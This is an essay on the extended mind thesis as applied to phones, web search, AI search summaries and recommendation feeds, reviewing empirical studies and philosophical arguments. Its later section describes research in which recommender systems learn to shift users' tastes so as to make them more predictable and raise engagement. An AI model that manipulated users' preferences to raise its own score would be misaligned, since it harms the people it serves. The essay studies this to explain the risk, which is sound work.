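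People rarely check a stored number before calling it, and they mostly believe their own notes. Notes about preferences are an exception. Chalmers said that his iPhone "harbors my desires", and gave his list of favourite dishes as an example. But such a list records what a diner used to like. He still relies on his appetite to know what he wants, and if he doesn't fancy an old favourite, he will order something else.

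Drivers' trust in an app's directions depends on where they are. Duus, Cooray and Page (2018), in *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*, describe a distinction between explicit trust, which follows a conscious evaluation of the information, and implicit trust, which doesn't. A driver may trust the app implicitly in an unfamiliar city but overrule it two streets from home. For that driver, the app would meet the condition of automatic belief in the unfamiliar city but not near home.

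The three uses differ most on past endorsement. The owner usually typed or saved the contacts and wrote the notes, but has never seen the route, which the app worked out a moment ago. Dropping past endorsement would let the route qualify, but it would also raise Rupert's problem with directory enquiries, because the driver would already have beliefs about the way to every address on the map.

The case for counting a phone's directions as part of the mind is stronger if we treat them as a process rather than a stored belief. Working out a route in the head is thinking, so under the parity principle the phone's calculation might count too. The comparison with Tetris is imperfect, though, because the player sees the turned shape and judges whether it fits, while a driver who obeys each instruction receives only the conclusion, as they would from a passenger with a map. A defender can answer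 that we are often aware of only the conclusion of thinking inside the head too, as when a name suddenly comes to mind. That seems right, but then we need some other reason not to count the passenger's route-planning as part of the driver's mind.

Even contacts, which do well on all four tests, are used differently from Otto's address. Otto reads the address and uses it to find his way. Someone who taps "Mum" never sees the digits, because the phone retrieves them and dials. The owner knows how to call their mother, but it is doubtful that they believe anything about her number, just as people can bend a finger without any beliefs about the nerves involved. They use the number as Otto uses his address only when they have to read it, say to copy it onto a form.

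The best candidate for a part of the mind is therefore the notes of someone who habitually writes things down and looks them up, and who believes what they find. Most of what people do on phones is nothing like this. Even for such a person, the candidate is the notes rather than the whole phone, which holds them much as Otto's coat pocket holds his notebook.

### Information that is not in the phone

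Otto's notebook contains the address he looks up, but a connected phone often provides access to information it doesn't contain, as Smart (2017) points out in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*. If the network fails, the owner still has the phone but can no longer use that information to guide what they do. Clark and Chalmers's condition that the resource be reliably available doesn't distinguish between having the device and having access to the information, because anyone who has the notebook also has what is written in it.

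Smart concludes that it matters whether the information is available, not which device provides it. He doubts that availability needs to be a separate condition, since information that is easy to access must already be available. People can also reach the same notes through a phone, a laptop or a watch, so requiring a particular device may not make sense.

Contacts and notes saved on a phone are available in a tunnel, but live traffic directions are not. Notes backed up to a company's servers survive the loss of the phone, whereas Otto would lose all his notes if he left his notebook on a train. Whether the phone's owner has the information therefore doesn't depend only on whether they are carrying the phone.

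Smart then imagines that Otto replaces his notebook with a smartphone and keeps his notes in a database on the other side of the planet. Many people will resist calling the database part of Otto's mind. A rule could require every part of the mind to be in direct contact with the body's senses or movements, which would include the phone but exclude the database. Smart thinks this rule would leave very little chance of extending a mind through the internet.

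He answers the worry about distance with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Surgeons remove a person's hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories. They keep it alive in a jar on another continent and reconnect it to the rest of the brain over the internet. If the person remembers as well as before, it is hard to deny that the hippocampus is still part of their mind, so distance alone can't rule out a server being part of a mind too.

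The thought experiment counters the objection that servers are too far away to be part of a mind, but servers differ from the hippocampus in other ways. The hippocampus was part of the person's mind before the surgeons moved it, while the database still has to be shown to be part of one. Somebody else also owns the database and can change the terms of access or close the service. Otto could lose his notebook or have it stolen, but he didn't need a company to stay in business in order to read it.

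Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, gives a working example in which a gallery visitor wears a headset and asks it to identify a painting. The headset photographs the painting and sends the picture to a Google image-recognition service, which returns keywords. The app checks these against a machine-readable version of Wikipedia and displays the title and artist. Smart argues that a visitor who answers questions this way as well as someone who knows the paintings may deserve the same credit for knowledge. But the headset contained none of the answers, and the visitor had not accepted them beforehand. Smart uses the case to ask whether the conditions drawn from Otto apply to all technology or only describe notebooks. If they only describe notebooks, whether a technology meets them matters less than it seemed.

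### A phone on the desk

Psychologists have tested whether a phone's location affects how well its owner thinks. Ward and colleagues randomly assigned 548 undergraduates to leave their phones face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room, and analysed the results of 520. With their phones silenced, the students took a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and a test of fluid intelligence, in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern. UdK Berlin's *Brain Drain*, a summary of the study, reports that students whose phones were in another room did better than those with phones on the desk (p = 0.002). Those with phones in a pocket or bag did not differ significantly from either group.

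The students did not report thinking about their phones more when the phones were nearby. Ward and colleagues suggest that a phone attracts its owner's attention automatically, as hearing one's own name does, and that resisting it uses mental capacity needed for the test. In a second experiment, the effect on working memory was largest for people who depended most on their phones.

This "brain drain" effect has not replicated well. The British Psychological Society reported that a partial replication led by Matthias Hartmann found no evidence of it. *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance* (Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg, 2023) found that people concentrated worse with a phone present, but Ward's second experiment had shown no effect on sustained attention, so the positive results differ on what a phone impairs.

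Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, disagree about whether there is any effect but agree that it is small at most. They express it as a difference in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores:

- Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, pooled 22 studies and found an effect of −0.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.24 to −0.03. Among the kinds of test, only those of memory showed a significant effect (−0.23). Their studies included people using phones as well as people merely near them, so the figure can't tell us what presence alone does.
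- Hartanto, Lua and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, pooled 166 effects from 33 studies in which the phone was visible but not in use. They found −0.02, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.01, and no larger effect among people who depended heavily on their phones.
- Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, analysed 56 effects from 7,093 people and found a single significant result, which, according to a podcast transcript on LingQ, was for working memory. Ward told Scientific American that this supported the view that phones interfere with working memory in particular.

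Hartanto and colleagues' estimate is the most relevant to the mere presence of a phone, and is very close to zero. A slight effect on working memory remains possible.

Even a large effect would have been strange evidence for the extension claim, because Ward's explanation is that owners have to keep the phone out of their thoughts. Hartanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Thornton and colleagues in which people did worse on harder tasks when they could see the experimenter's phone than when they saw a spiral notebook of similar size. Nobody would say that the experimenter's phone was part of the participants' minds. A later replication did not find the effect on one of those tasks.

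### What separation and GPS studies can show

Ward and colleagues report that a 2015 study by Clayton, Leshner and Almond found that forced separation from one's ringing phone can raise heart rate and anxiety and lower performance on mental tasks. This doesn't establish that the phone had become part of its owner, because an unanswered call is a worry in itself. A parent who heard a baby crying behind a locked door would also do badly on a puzzle. The finding shows that people care about their calls, but separating that from the loss of a mental resource would require a test with a silent phone.

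If people did worse when their phones went silent, that would not show whether the phone is part of the mind either, for the same reason as with the commuter whose car breaks down. Both the extended mind thesis and the scaffolding view predict that people will do worse without a resource they rely on.

Long-term studies of navigation raise the same difficulty. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, how many hours they had used GPS in their lives. The drivers then looked for objects in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. In one maze, they learned which paths held objects, and the experimenters then presented the paths in new pairs. Drivers who had learned where the paths lay in relation to the landmarks could still choose correctly,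 while those who had memorised directions such as "go left when I see the pyramids" tended to choose the wrong path.

Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on their first test on the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22) and at drawing a map of the other maze (−0.22), and they noticed slightly fewer landmarks (−0.26). A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS experience accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers about three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures. The correlation for map drawing was −0.52, but the confidence interval was wide (−0.79 to −0.21) because the sample was so small.

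Some of these correlations could be due to chance. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 55 main correlations between GPS habits and maze performance, and 16 were significant. That is more than one would expect from chance alone, but they used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant.

They also argue that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. This argument depends on people's ratings tracking their ability, and in this study they mostly didn't. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but did worse when the paths came in new pairs, and their ratings had no significant relation to anything in the second maze. People who are bad at building mental maps may have used GPS more from the start. *How is GPS used?* (2024) lists several other studies that connect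 reliance on GPS with poorer spatial abilities, but these correlations don't show which came first either.

If GPS does weaken spatial memory, a supporter of the extension claim could say that the work has moved from the brain to the phone, and that testing drivers without GPS is like testing Otto without his notebook. Yet skills also fade when people hire someone else to do the job. Dahmani and Bohbot cite earlier experiments in which people who followed GPS learned less about a route than people who used a map or were guided by an experimenter. If the driver and phone together make up one navigator, that navigator can reach the museum and still know little about what is near it, unless the driver also looks that up on the phone.

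### Two weeks without mobile internet

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that the extension claim would not lead one to expect. The researchers recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones, including Wi-Fi, for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on other devices. One group began the block immediately, and the other began after two weeks of normal phone use.

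In the first group, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161. Across both groups, people improved in well-being (an effect of 0.45), mental health (0.56) and sustained attention (0.23). These effects are the average change divided by the spread of the changes, so they are not directly comparable with those for phones on desks. In the five-minute attention test, people had to press a key when they saw a city but not when they saw a mountain. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain in attention to reversing about ten years of age-related decline. The gain probably did not come from practice, because the second group took the test twice before its block and did not improve.

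The mood results are less certain. Participants knew that the study was about phones and well-being, and 83 per cent were clearly motivated to cut down, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Expectations are less likely to affect the attention test, though people who expect to concentrate better may try harder.

Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the block, and 119, about a quarter, kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis included people who broke the rules, as long as they completed the surveys, and still showed gains. People need mobile internet for maps and work, and the researchers paid them whether or not they complied, so the low compliance isn't necessarily proof of how hard phones are to resist, though Altman might see it that way.

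Taking away part of someone's mind should normally make them think worse, so an improvement counts against the view that the connected phone as a whole is part of the mind. It doesn't refute that view, since people might also concentrate better without an intrusive memory or a craving. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) reports a shorter German trial, which suggests that the amount of use matters more than having the phone at all. People who cut their use by an hour a day for a week benefited more, and for longer, than those who gave up their phones completely.

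The block also left available the phone uses that most plausibly count as part of a mind. It cut off feeds, search and live directions, but saved numbers and notes work without the internet. Castelo and colleagues tested whether participants could keep their attention on pictures of cities, a task that phones had never done for them, but not whether they missed more appointments or got lost more often. The gains could therefore have come with losses in the tasks that people had handed to their phones.

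## Web search: knowing a fact and knowing where to find it

A person with a phone can find the population of Guadalajara, Mexico, within seconds. If web search is part of that person's mind, they may believe the figure before they look it up, as Otto supposedly did with the museum's address. Clark thinks they don't, because people don't automatically believe what they find on Google.

Smart replies that this is a claim about how users behave, which philosophers can't settle by reflection. People ought to be wary of what they read online, since strangers write most of it, but it doesn't follow that they are. He also thinks people can easily read the condition too strictly. Brains automatically check their own memories, which is why a name can come to mind and feel wrong. Clark allows Otto the same quick checks on his notebook and only rules out stopping to investigate its contents. So someone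 who dismisses an absurd result at a glance and believes the rest might meet the condition.

Some evidence suggests that people trust the order of search results without thinking. *Cognition and the Web* (Heersmink and Sutton, 2018) cites an eye-tracking study by Pan and colleagues in which students preferred links near the top of Google's list even when the descriptions under them were less relevant to the task. But a student can click the top link out of habit and still doubt what the page says.

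### Laura and the two cities

Suppose some users do automatically believe what they find. Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, argues that anyone who accepts Otto's case must then accept that these users know an enormous amount. He imagines Laura, who habitually checks basic facts on Wikipedia on her phone whenever her memory fails. Her use of Wikipedia meets all three trust and glue conditions because she always has her phone with her, finds the facts quickly and believes them, since she rightly thinks Wikipedia is more reliable than her own memory for things like city populations. So Laura seems to have millions of standing beliefs, including the birth dates of Moroccan politicians and the coordinates of villages in Indonesia.

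Ludwig doesn't count everything on the site. Laura can find Charles Darwin's year of birth in the first sentence of his article, but she would have to read a lot of text to learn that he became Secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, so only the birth year is easy enough to reach. Smart objects that a fact's position on the page changes as people edit the article or view it on another device. The position matters less when a voice assistant speaks the answer, as Smart's phone did when he asked it about Darwin's birth.

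Requiring past endorsement would seem to stop the explosion, because Laura never accepted most of these facts beforehand. In response, Ludwig supposes that she also edits Wikipedia, uploading large datasets without keeping track of which articles she has changed. She has updated the population of Tijuana but not Guadalajara's, and has forgotten both facts. When she needs either number, she looks it up the same way and trusts it equally. Yet the past-endorsement requirement implies that she knows Tijuana's population and not Guadalajara's. Ludwig argues that no psychologist would have a use for this distinction. He also argues that it conflicts with the reason for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind, which was what the notebook does for him now, not how the entries got there.

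Opponents of the extended mind thesis can take Laura as proof that the thesis is absurd. Ludwig thinks its supporters might do better to accept that she knows all these things. He softens this conclusion by limiting it to simple facts, so Laura may know many dates in Darwin's life without understanding his work.

The oddest consequences remain even with that restriction. Standing beliefs do more than supply answers on request. If a friend mentions that Guadalajara is a small village, someone who knows its population will object, while Laura may just nod, because nothing prompts her to look it up. Otto has a similar problem with addresses he hasn't checked, but that is a reason to doubt his case rather than accept hers.

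Smart points out another consequence, which he calls "conjoined minds". If an online page can be part of one reader's mind, it can be part of many readers' minds at once. An editor who corrected a population figure overnight would then change what all those readers believed, though none of them had learned anything. It is simpler to say that they can all look up the corrected figure.

Even if Laura has these beliefs, they may not amount to knowledge. On one popular account, a person knows something only if they are right because of their own abilities. Smart argues that before Laura looks up a figure, the credit for its accuracy belongs to whoever put it online. She uses her own abilities when she picks a source and judges it, but by then she is forming an ordinary belief in her head, not an extended one.

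### Couples, offices and search engines

The psychologist Daniel Wegner offered another way to describe someone who doesn't know a fact but knows where to get it. In the 1980s, he proposed that couples and other close groups have a transactive memory, a shared system in which each person remembers some things and also remembers who knows the rest. Heersmink and Sutton describe the three processes he thought it needed. People learn what the others are likely to know, pass new information to whoever is best placed to keep it, and work out whom to ask. When friends invite a couple to dinner on Friday, for example, the partner who keeps the diary keeps track of the date, and the other only has to remember who keeps the diary.

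Two people can sometimes recall together what neither could alone. In an example that Heersmink and Sutton take from Harris and colleagues, a couple married for decades tried to remember a show from their honeymoon. The wife remembered that John Hanson was in it, which helped the husband remember the title, *Desert Song*, and she recognised it at once.

Wegner came to think that people treat the internet as they treat such a partner. "We become part of the Internet in a way," he told Harvard Magazine (*Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, 2011). That is nearly the reverse of the extension claim, which makes the internet part of the person. His view also credits the individual with less knowledge, since the partner who doesn't keep the diary still doesn't know the date of the dinner, even if the couple does.

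Heersmink and Sutton doubt that the web is even a partner in this sense. Users learn what they can expect to find online, and they know how to search for it. But they rarely store anything there themselves, because most of what they want is already there. The dependence also runs only one way, whereas partners rely on each other. Autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a query, offers cues of a sort, but they come from the user's past searches and other people's rather than from shared experience.

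Their title asks whether the web is extended, transactive or scaffolded. They rate each service on eight scales for a typical college student, rather than assigning it to one of those three categories. They treat a high overall score as a sign that the service may be part of an extended mind, and a low one as a sign of scaffolding. Five of the scales and the overall ratings are below.

| | Wikipedia | IMDB (a film database) | Google Search |
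|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | One-way | One-way or two-way | Two-way |
| Ease of access | High | High | High |
| Trust | Medium to high | High | High |
| Tailored to the user | No | Medium | High |
| Effect on the user's habits of memory and thought | Low to medium | Low to medium | High |
| Overall | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |

They conclude that most web use is scaffolding, which supports the mind without being part of it. Personal calendars, notes and to-do lists stored online come closer to being part of the mind, because users put the information there themselves and later retrieve it.

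Google's rating looks generous. Heersmink and Sutton define a two-way flow as storing information and retrieving it later, yet they credit Google with one because users type in a query and get results. Typing a query doesn't store the information that comes back, just as asking a librarian a question doesn't store anything in the library. They also have to change what trust means for Google, since a search engine mostly points to other people's pages, so its high trust score concerns its suggestions and rankings. At most, that score supports counting the finding of facts, but not the facts themselves, as part of the user's thinking.

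### The Google effect

Wegner's view of the internet rested on four experiments with Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu, published as *Google effects on memory* (2011). In the best known, people typed 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", into a computer. Half the people believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased recalled about 30 per cent of them afterwards, compared with about 20 per cent for those who expected them to be saved. Asking people to try to remember the statements made little difference.

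In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with names like "Facts" and "Data". People named the right folder about half the time but recalled only about a quarter of the statements. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who expect to have access to information remember where to find it better than they remember the information itself. But the folders were easier to get right, because the question about the folder reminded people what the statement was about and a pure guess would be right one time in six, while hardly anyone could guess a whole statement.

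None of this involved searching the web. The British Psychological Society noted that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. If so, people have shown the "Google effect" for as long as they have made lists.

The experiment most directly about Google did not replicate. Sparrow and colleagues asked people hard trivia questions, then showed them words in coloured type. People were slower to name the colour of computer words, such as "Google" and "Yahoo", than of other words, which suggested that the questions had made them think of computers. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated the test with 234 people, compared with 69 in the original (*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, 2018). The effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.37 to 0.05 and was no longer significant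 (p = 0.45).

Sparrow and colleagues did not supply their materials or comment on the replication plan beforehand. They later pointed out that their participants had to remember a new six-digit number for each word, while those in the replication kept the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues thought this was an implausible explanation for the failure but couldn't rule it out. Their project failed to replicate 8 of the 21 prominent findings it tested, including this one, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

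FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this single failure under the title of the whole paper, which could lead readers to think the memory results, which Camerer and colleagues didn't test, had failed too. Later experiments have reproduced the poorer memory for saved statements, but only when a practice round first showed people that the computer saved things reliably. Gong and Yang's 2024 meta-analysis of Google effects is little help in judging the size of the effect, because it combines studies of memory with studies of mental effort and self-confidence.

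Forgetting what one has saved can also be useful. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* reports three experiments in which saving one file before studying a second helped people remember the second. Saving did not help when people thought it was unreliable. People seem to adjust their effort to how much they can depend on the store, as the trust and glue conditions would suggest. But they do the same with ordinary equipment, for example when they stop carrying an umbrella because they keep one at the office.

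### Mistaking online knowledge for one's own

If search were joined to the mind, its users might not notice where their own knowledge stopped. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) tested this in nine experiments. Some people looked online for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others could not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as how tornadoes form, without any help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when the comparison group had read the same explanations without searching, and even when the searches had turned up nothing useful.

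Adrian Ward, who also led the study of phones on desks, reported in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021) that people who had used Google to answer a general-knowledge quiz became more confident in their own memories. They predicted that they would do better on another quiz without Google, but they did no better than other people. The extra confidence disappeared when Ward slowed the search results, which suggests that speed helps people mistake a retrieved answer for a remembered one.

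A supporter of the extension claim could deny that these people are making a mistake. If Google is part of their minds, they are right to count its contents as their own knowledge, just as Inga is right to say she knows the museum's address before she has recalled it. This reply might work for a vague question about how much someone knows, but it doesn't work for Ward's quiz, because he told people they would have to answer without outside help and they still overestimated how well they would do.

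The experiments show that search can *feel* like memory, which counts in favour of the extension claim. But Otto takes his notebook everywhere because he knows he needs it. Someone who confuses Google with their own memory is less likely to notice what they would lose without it. Storm, who studies memory and technology, reports that using the internet to look up some information can also affect how much people rely on it to look up other information.

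### Do search engines decide what people think?

Altman wrote that search engines "decide what we think". Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015) comes closest to testing this. It describes five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, who used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but the top results favoured one candidate for some participants and the rival for others. The biased rankings shifted preferences by 20 per cent or more, and many people didn't notice the bias.

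That figure measures growth in the favoured candidate's support, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 in a group of 100 counts as 20 per cent, although only 10 people have switched. Most of the American participants were reading about an Australian election, about which they had little reason to have a view and no other source of information. The shift was smaller among the Indian participants, who were about to vote in an election of their own.

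Because Epstein and Robertson assigned the rankings at random, their experiments are good evidence that the order of search results can change people's opinions. The experiments don't show that order alone determines those opinions, and their 2017 follow-up with David Lazer and Christo Wilson suggests that it doesn't, because warning people about biased rankings reduced the effect.

Studies of real searches suggest that much of the bias comes from users themselves. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (2023), Robertson and colleagues recorded what Americans saw on Google, and what they went on to read, around the elections of 2018 and 2020. The news people chose was more partisan than the news in their results. Ranking may still have an influence, since people can't choose a page they never see. But Altman's sentence omits the user's choices, which in this study did more than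 the search engine to make the reading partisan.

### AI summaries and the trust dilemma

Clark's argument assumed that a searcher gets a list of pages and has to judge them. Google now often puts an AI-written summary above the list. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced a summary. When a results page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits and on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent. When it had none, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. They stopped browsing after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

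People rarely check a summary by opening its sources, but that doesn't mean they believe it. They may have wanted only a reminder, or may have given up. Searches with summaries also differed from those without, since Pew didn't assign summaries at random and they appeared more often for long queries and full questions. Among Americans who had seen such summaries, only 6 per cent told Pew they trusted them "a lot", though about half had at least some trust.

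In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people compared cars using either ordinary search or a search tool based on a language model. Those using the language model were faster and about as accurate on routine questions, but when it gave them false figures, they often repeated them. They caught more of these errors when the tool highlighted figures that were likely to be wrong. So at least some users behave as Smart suspected rather than as Clark assumed.

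This creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes search will become part of the mind. The less people question what they find, the better search meets the condition of automatic belief, but the more easily it can mislead them. Heersmink and Sutton repeat an example from the philosopher Michael Lynch, who asked Google what had happened to the dinosaurs. The highlighted answer at the top of the page was that the Bible explains dinosaurs within a history of thousands of years, and that people use dinosaurs to "indoctrinate" others with the idea of a much older Earth. The answer came from a creationist website that had reached the top through search engine optimisation (designing pages to rank highly). Checking the answer would have left a reader better informed, but only believing it at once would have met Clark's condition.

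In *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Record and Miller argue that everyday tasks carry a responsibility to check one's information, and that the trust and glue conditions are incompatible with this responsibility. They see little hope of repairing the conditions, and want philosophers to drop the trust condition and reconsider the extended mind thesis. That seems too quick, because human memory also misleads people who never question it, yet it is part of the mind. The dilemma shows only that bringing search into the mind could leave a person worse off, not that search must stay outside it.

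A user might escape the dilemma by learning to notice doubtful sources without deliberate effort, much as people sometimes notice that a memory is false. Clark's account allows such automatic checks. But the habit is hard to learn if users check sources by searching again. In experiments Aslett and colleagues published in 2024, people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them, partly because the searches led some of them to other unreliable pages.

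## Recommendation feeds: an extension of the user or a system with its own aims

A web search begins with the user's question, whereas a recommendation feed supplies posts and videos unprompted. The feed's ordering therefore affects what users think about next as well as what they find out. Feeds are also Altman's best example of the control claim. Whether a feed is part of its user or works against them depends a good deal on how companies build it.

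### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, along with a description of the main stages (X (2026)). A feed of this kind runs in a cycle:

1. The system collects candidates. It takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the network for posts that resemble what the user has responded to before. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from people the user has blocked.
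2. A model predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply, share it, watch the video, block the author and so on. It bases these predictions on what the user has done in the past.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.
4. It sorts the posts by score, after adjustments such as marking down repeated posts by one author, and shows the user the top of the list.
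5. The platform records what the user does, and this becomes part of the history behind the next set of predictions.
6. Engineers retrain the model on the new records, so that it keeps up with what users now do.

The weights in the third step matter a great deal. In an invented example, a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1 per cent chance of replying to it and a 0.5 per cent chance of pressing "not interested". For a stranger's rant about cyclists, the chances are 4, 6 and 3 per cent.

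| Weights for like, reply and "not interested" | Holiday photo | Rant about cyclists | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 0 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 | Photo |
| 1, 10 and 0 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 | Rant |
| 1, 10 and −20 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.04 | Photo |

The user and the posts are the same in every row. Only the company's choice of weights has changed.

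X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* goes through them. The model made about sixty predictions for each post, and the weights included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The formula multiplies −234 by the usually tiny probability that this particular user will report the post. It doesn't count reports, so the many people who concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes were mistaken.

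### The feed and the notebook

A feed is a much worse store of beliefs than Otto's notebook. Otto wrote his notes himself and accepted them as he wrote, but someone scrolling through a feed has neither written nor accepted most of what is in it, and may not believe it when they read it. They also can't rely on finding the same post there tomorrow.

Supporters of the extension claim have a stronger argument if they focus on how the feed selects posts. In a crowded room, the brain picks out a few things to notice and ignores the rest. If a feed selects in a similar way, then under the parity principle that selection might count as part of the user's thinking, whether or not the posts themselves do.

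If a feed is compared to a person's own attention, it matters less that the user hasn't endorsed its contents, because nobody approves in advance what will catch their eye. People also can't inspect how their own brains select what they notice. X's users can see more of how their feed is selected, though less than the published weights suggest. X wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and left the model to learn relevance from behaviour, so a user can find out how much a predicted reply counts towards a post's ranking, but not why the model expects them to reply. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick examined a later release and could not confirm that one new rule was in force, because a switch for it was missing from the public code.

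The more important difference is that the user doesn't set the feed's goal. According to Mick, X changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. If the feed were part of its users' minds, each change would have altered how all those minds direct their attention. This is the same problem as Smart's conjoined minds.

Users have some influence over their feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, written about an earlier version of the formula, pointed out that the heavy weight on negative feedback let people improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. But this feedback changes the model's predictions about the user, not the weights, so the platform still decides what counts as a good recommendation.

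People didn't choose the goals of their own brains either, such as seeking out sugar. But Sterelny's objection to the notebook also applies to feeds. The parts of a body mostly live or die together, whereas a company can profit from an evening on its feed that the user regrets.

### Why a feed might change its users

Altman wrote that the algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to. He noticed that he was angry and unhappy more often, and predicted that "attention hacking" would be "the sugar epidemic of this generation". He called it co-evolution: the machines change people, who then improve the machines. His evidence is only an account of his own habits, and it doesn't explain why ranking posts should change anybody.

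Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested that a system rewarded for every click can increase its reward either by getting better at predicting what the user will click on or by making the user easier to predict. Training can therefore favour changing the user, even if nobody at the company wants it to. The system's "aim" is only the score that training increases, so it doesn't need any concept of a person.

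Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe how a recommender could drive away users who are hard to predict or change the interests of those who stay. They also distinguish between an incentive existing and a system learning to follow it. If training rewards only the next click, a recommender normally has no way to learn that today's choice will bring more clicks next week.

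They found that this protection can fail. In a simulated news service, they trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Each recommender still learned only from immediate clicks, but the copying favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had happened to make their users more predictable. With copying, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further, than without it. The extra change appeared only among users of recommenders that were already more than 60 per cent accurate.

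This matters for a feed like X's, whose published formula scores each post by what the user is likely to do with it. If a company tried several versions of such a feed and kept the one people used longest, it would be doing something similar to the copying by hand.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues develop the argument in more detail in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented tastes as directions on a circle. Their simulated users started with tastes near 130 degrees, but users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could please them more reliably. A recommender that learned by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement (clicks, viewing time and similar behaviour) moved users far from their original tastes and made their tastes more alike. Another, which maximised only immediate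 engagement, did the same to a lesser degree.

The long-run recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, and the other scored 5.71. Carroll and colleagues then valued the same choices by the tastes users had started with. On that measure the long-run recommender scored −0.08, meaning its users had got nothing worthwhile, and the other scored 1.99. When the researchers penalised the long-run recommender for shifting users' tastes, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21.

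A change of taste needn't be bad, so Carroll and colleagues also compared each change with how tastes would have moved if users had seen random posts. They call this the "natural" shift, though it is natural only in that no algorithm chose the posts.

All of these results come from simulations designed so that recommendations could change users' tastes. In Krueger and colleagues' news service, showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-run recommender would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can produce recommenders that exploit this incentive if users are malleable in the right way. They don't show whether real users are malleable in that way, or whether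 any real feed has shifted their tastes.

Even if Russell is right about real feeds, his argument fits poorly with the idea that people have begun to merge with their technology. He describes a system whose score rises as a person changes, and the danger arises because the system and the person are separate.

### Potato chips and salad

Engagement can mislead a company even if nobody's tastes change and the company wants only to make its users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

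Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that the user continues regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

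If the user visits at all, the expected results are:

Length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

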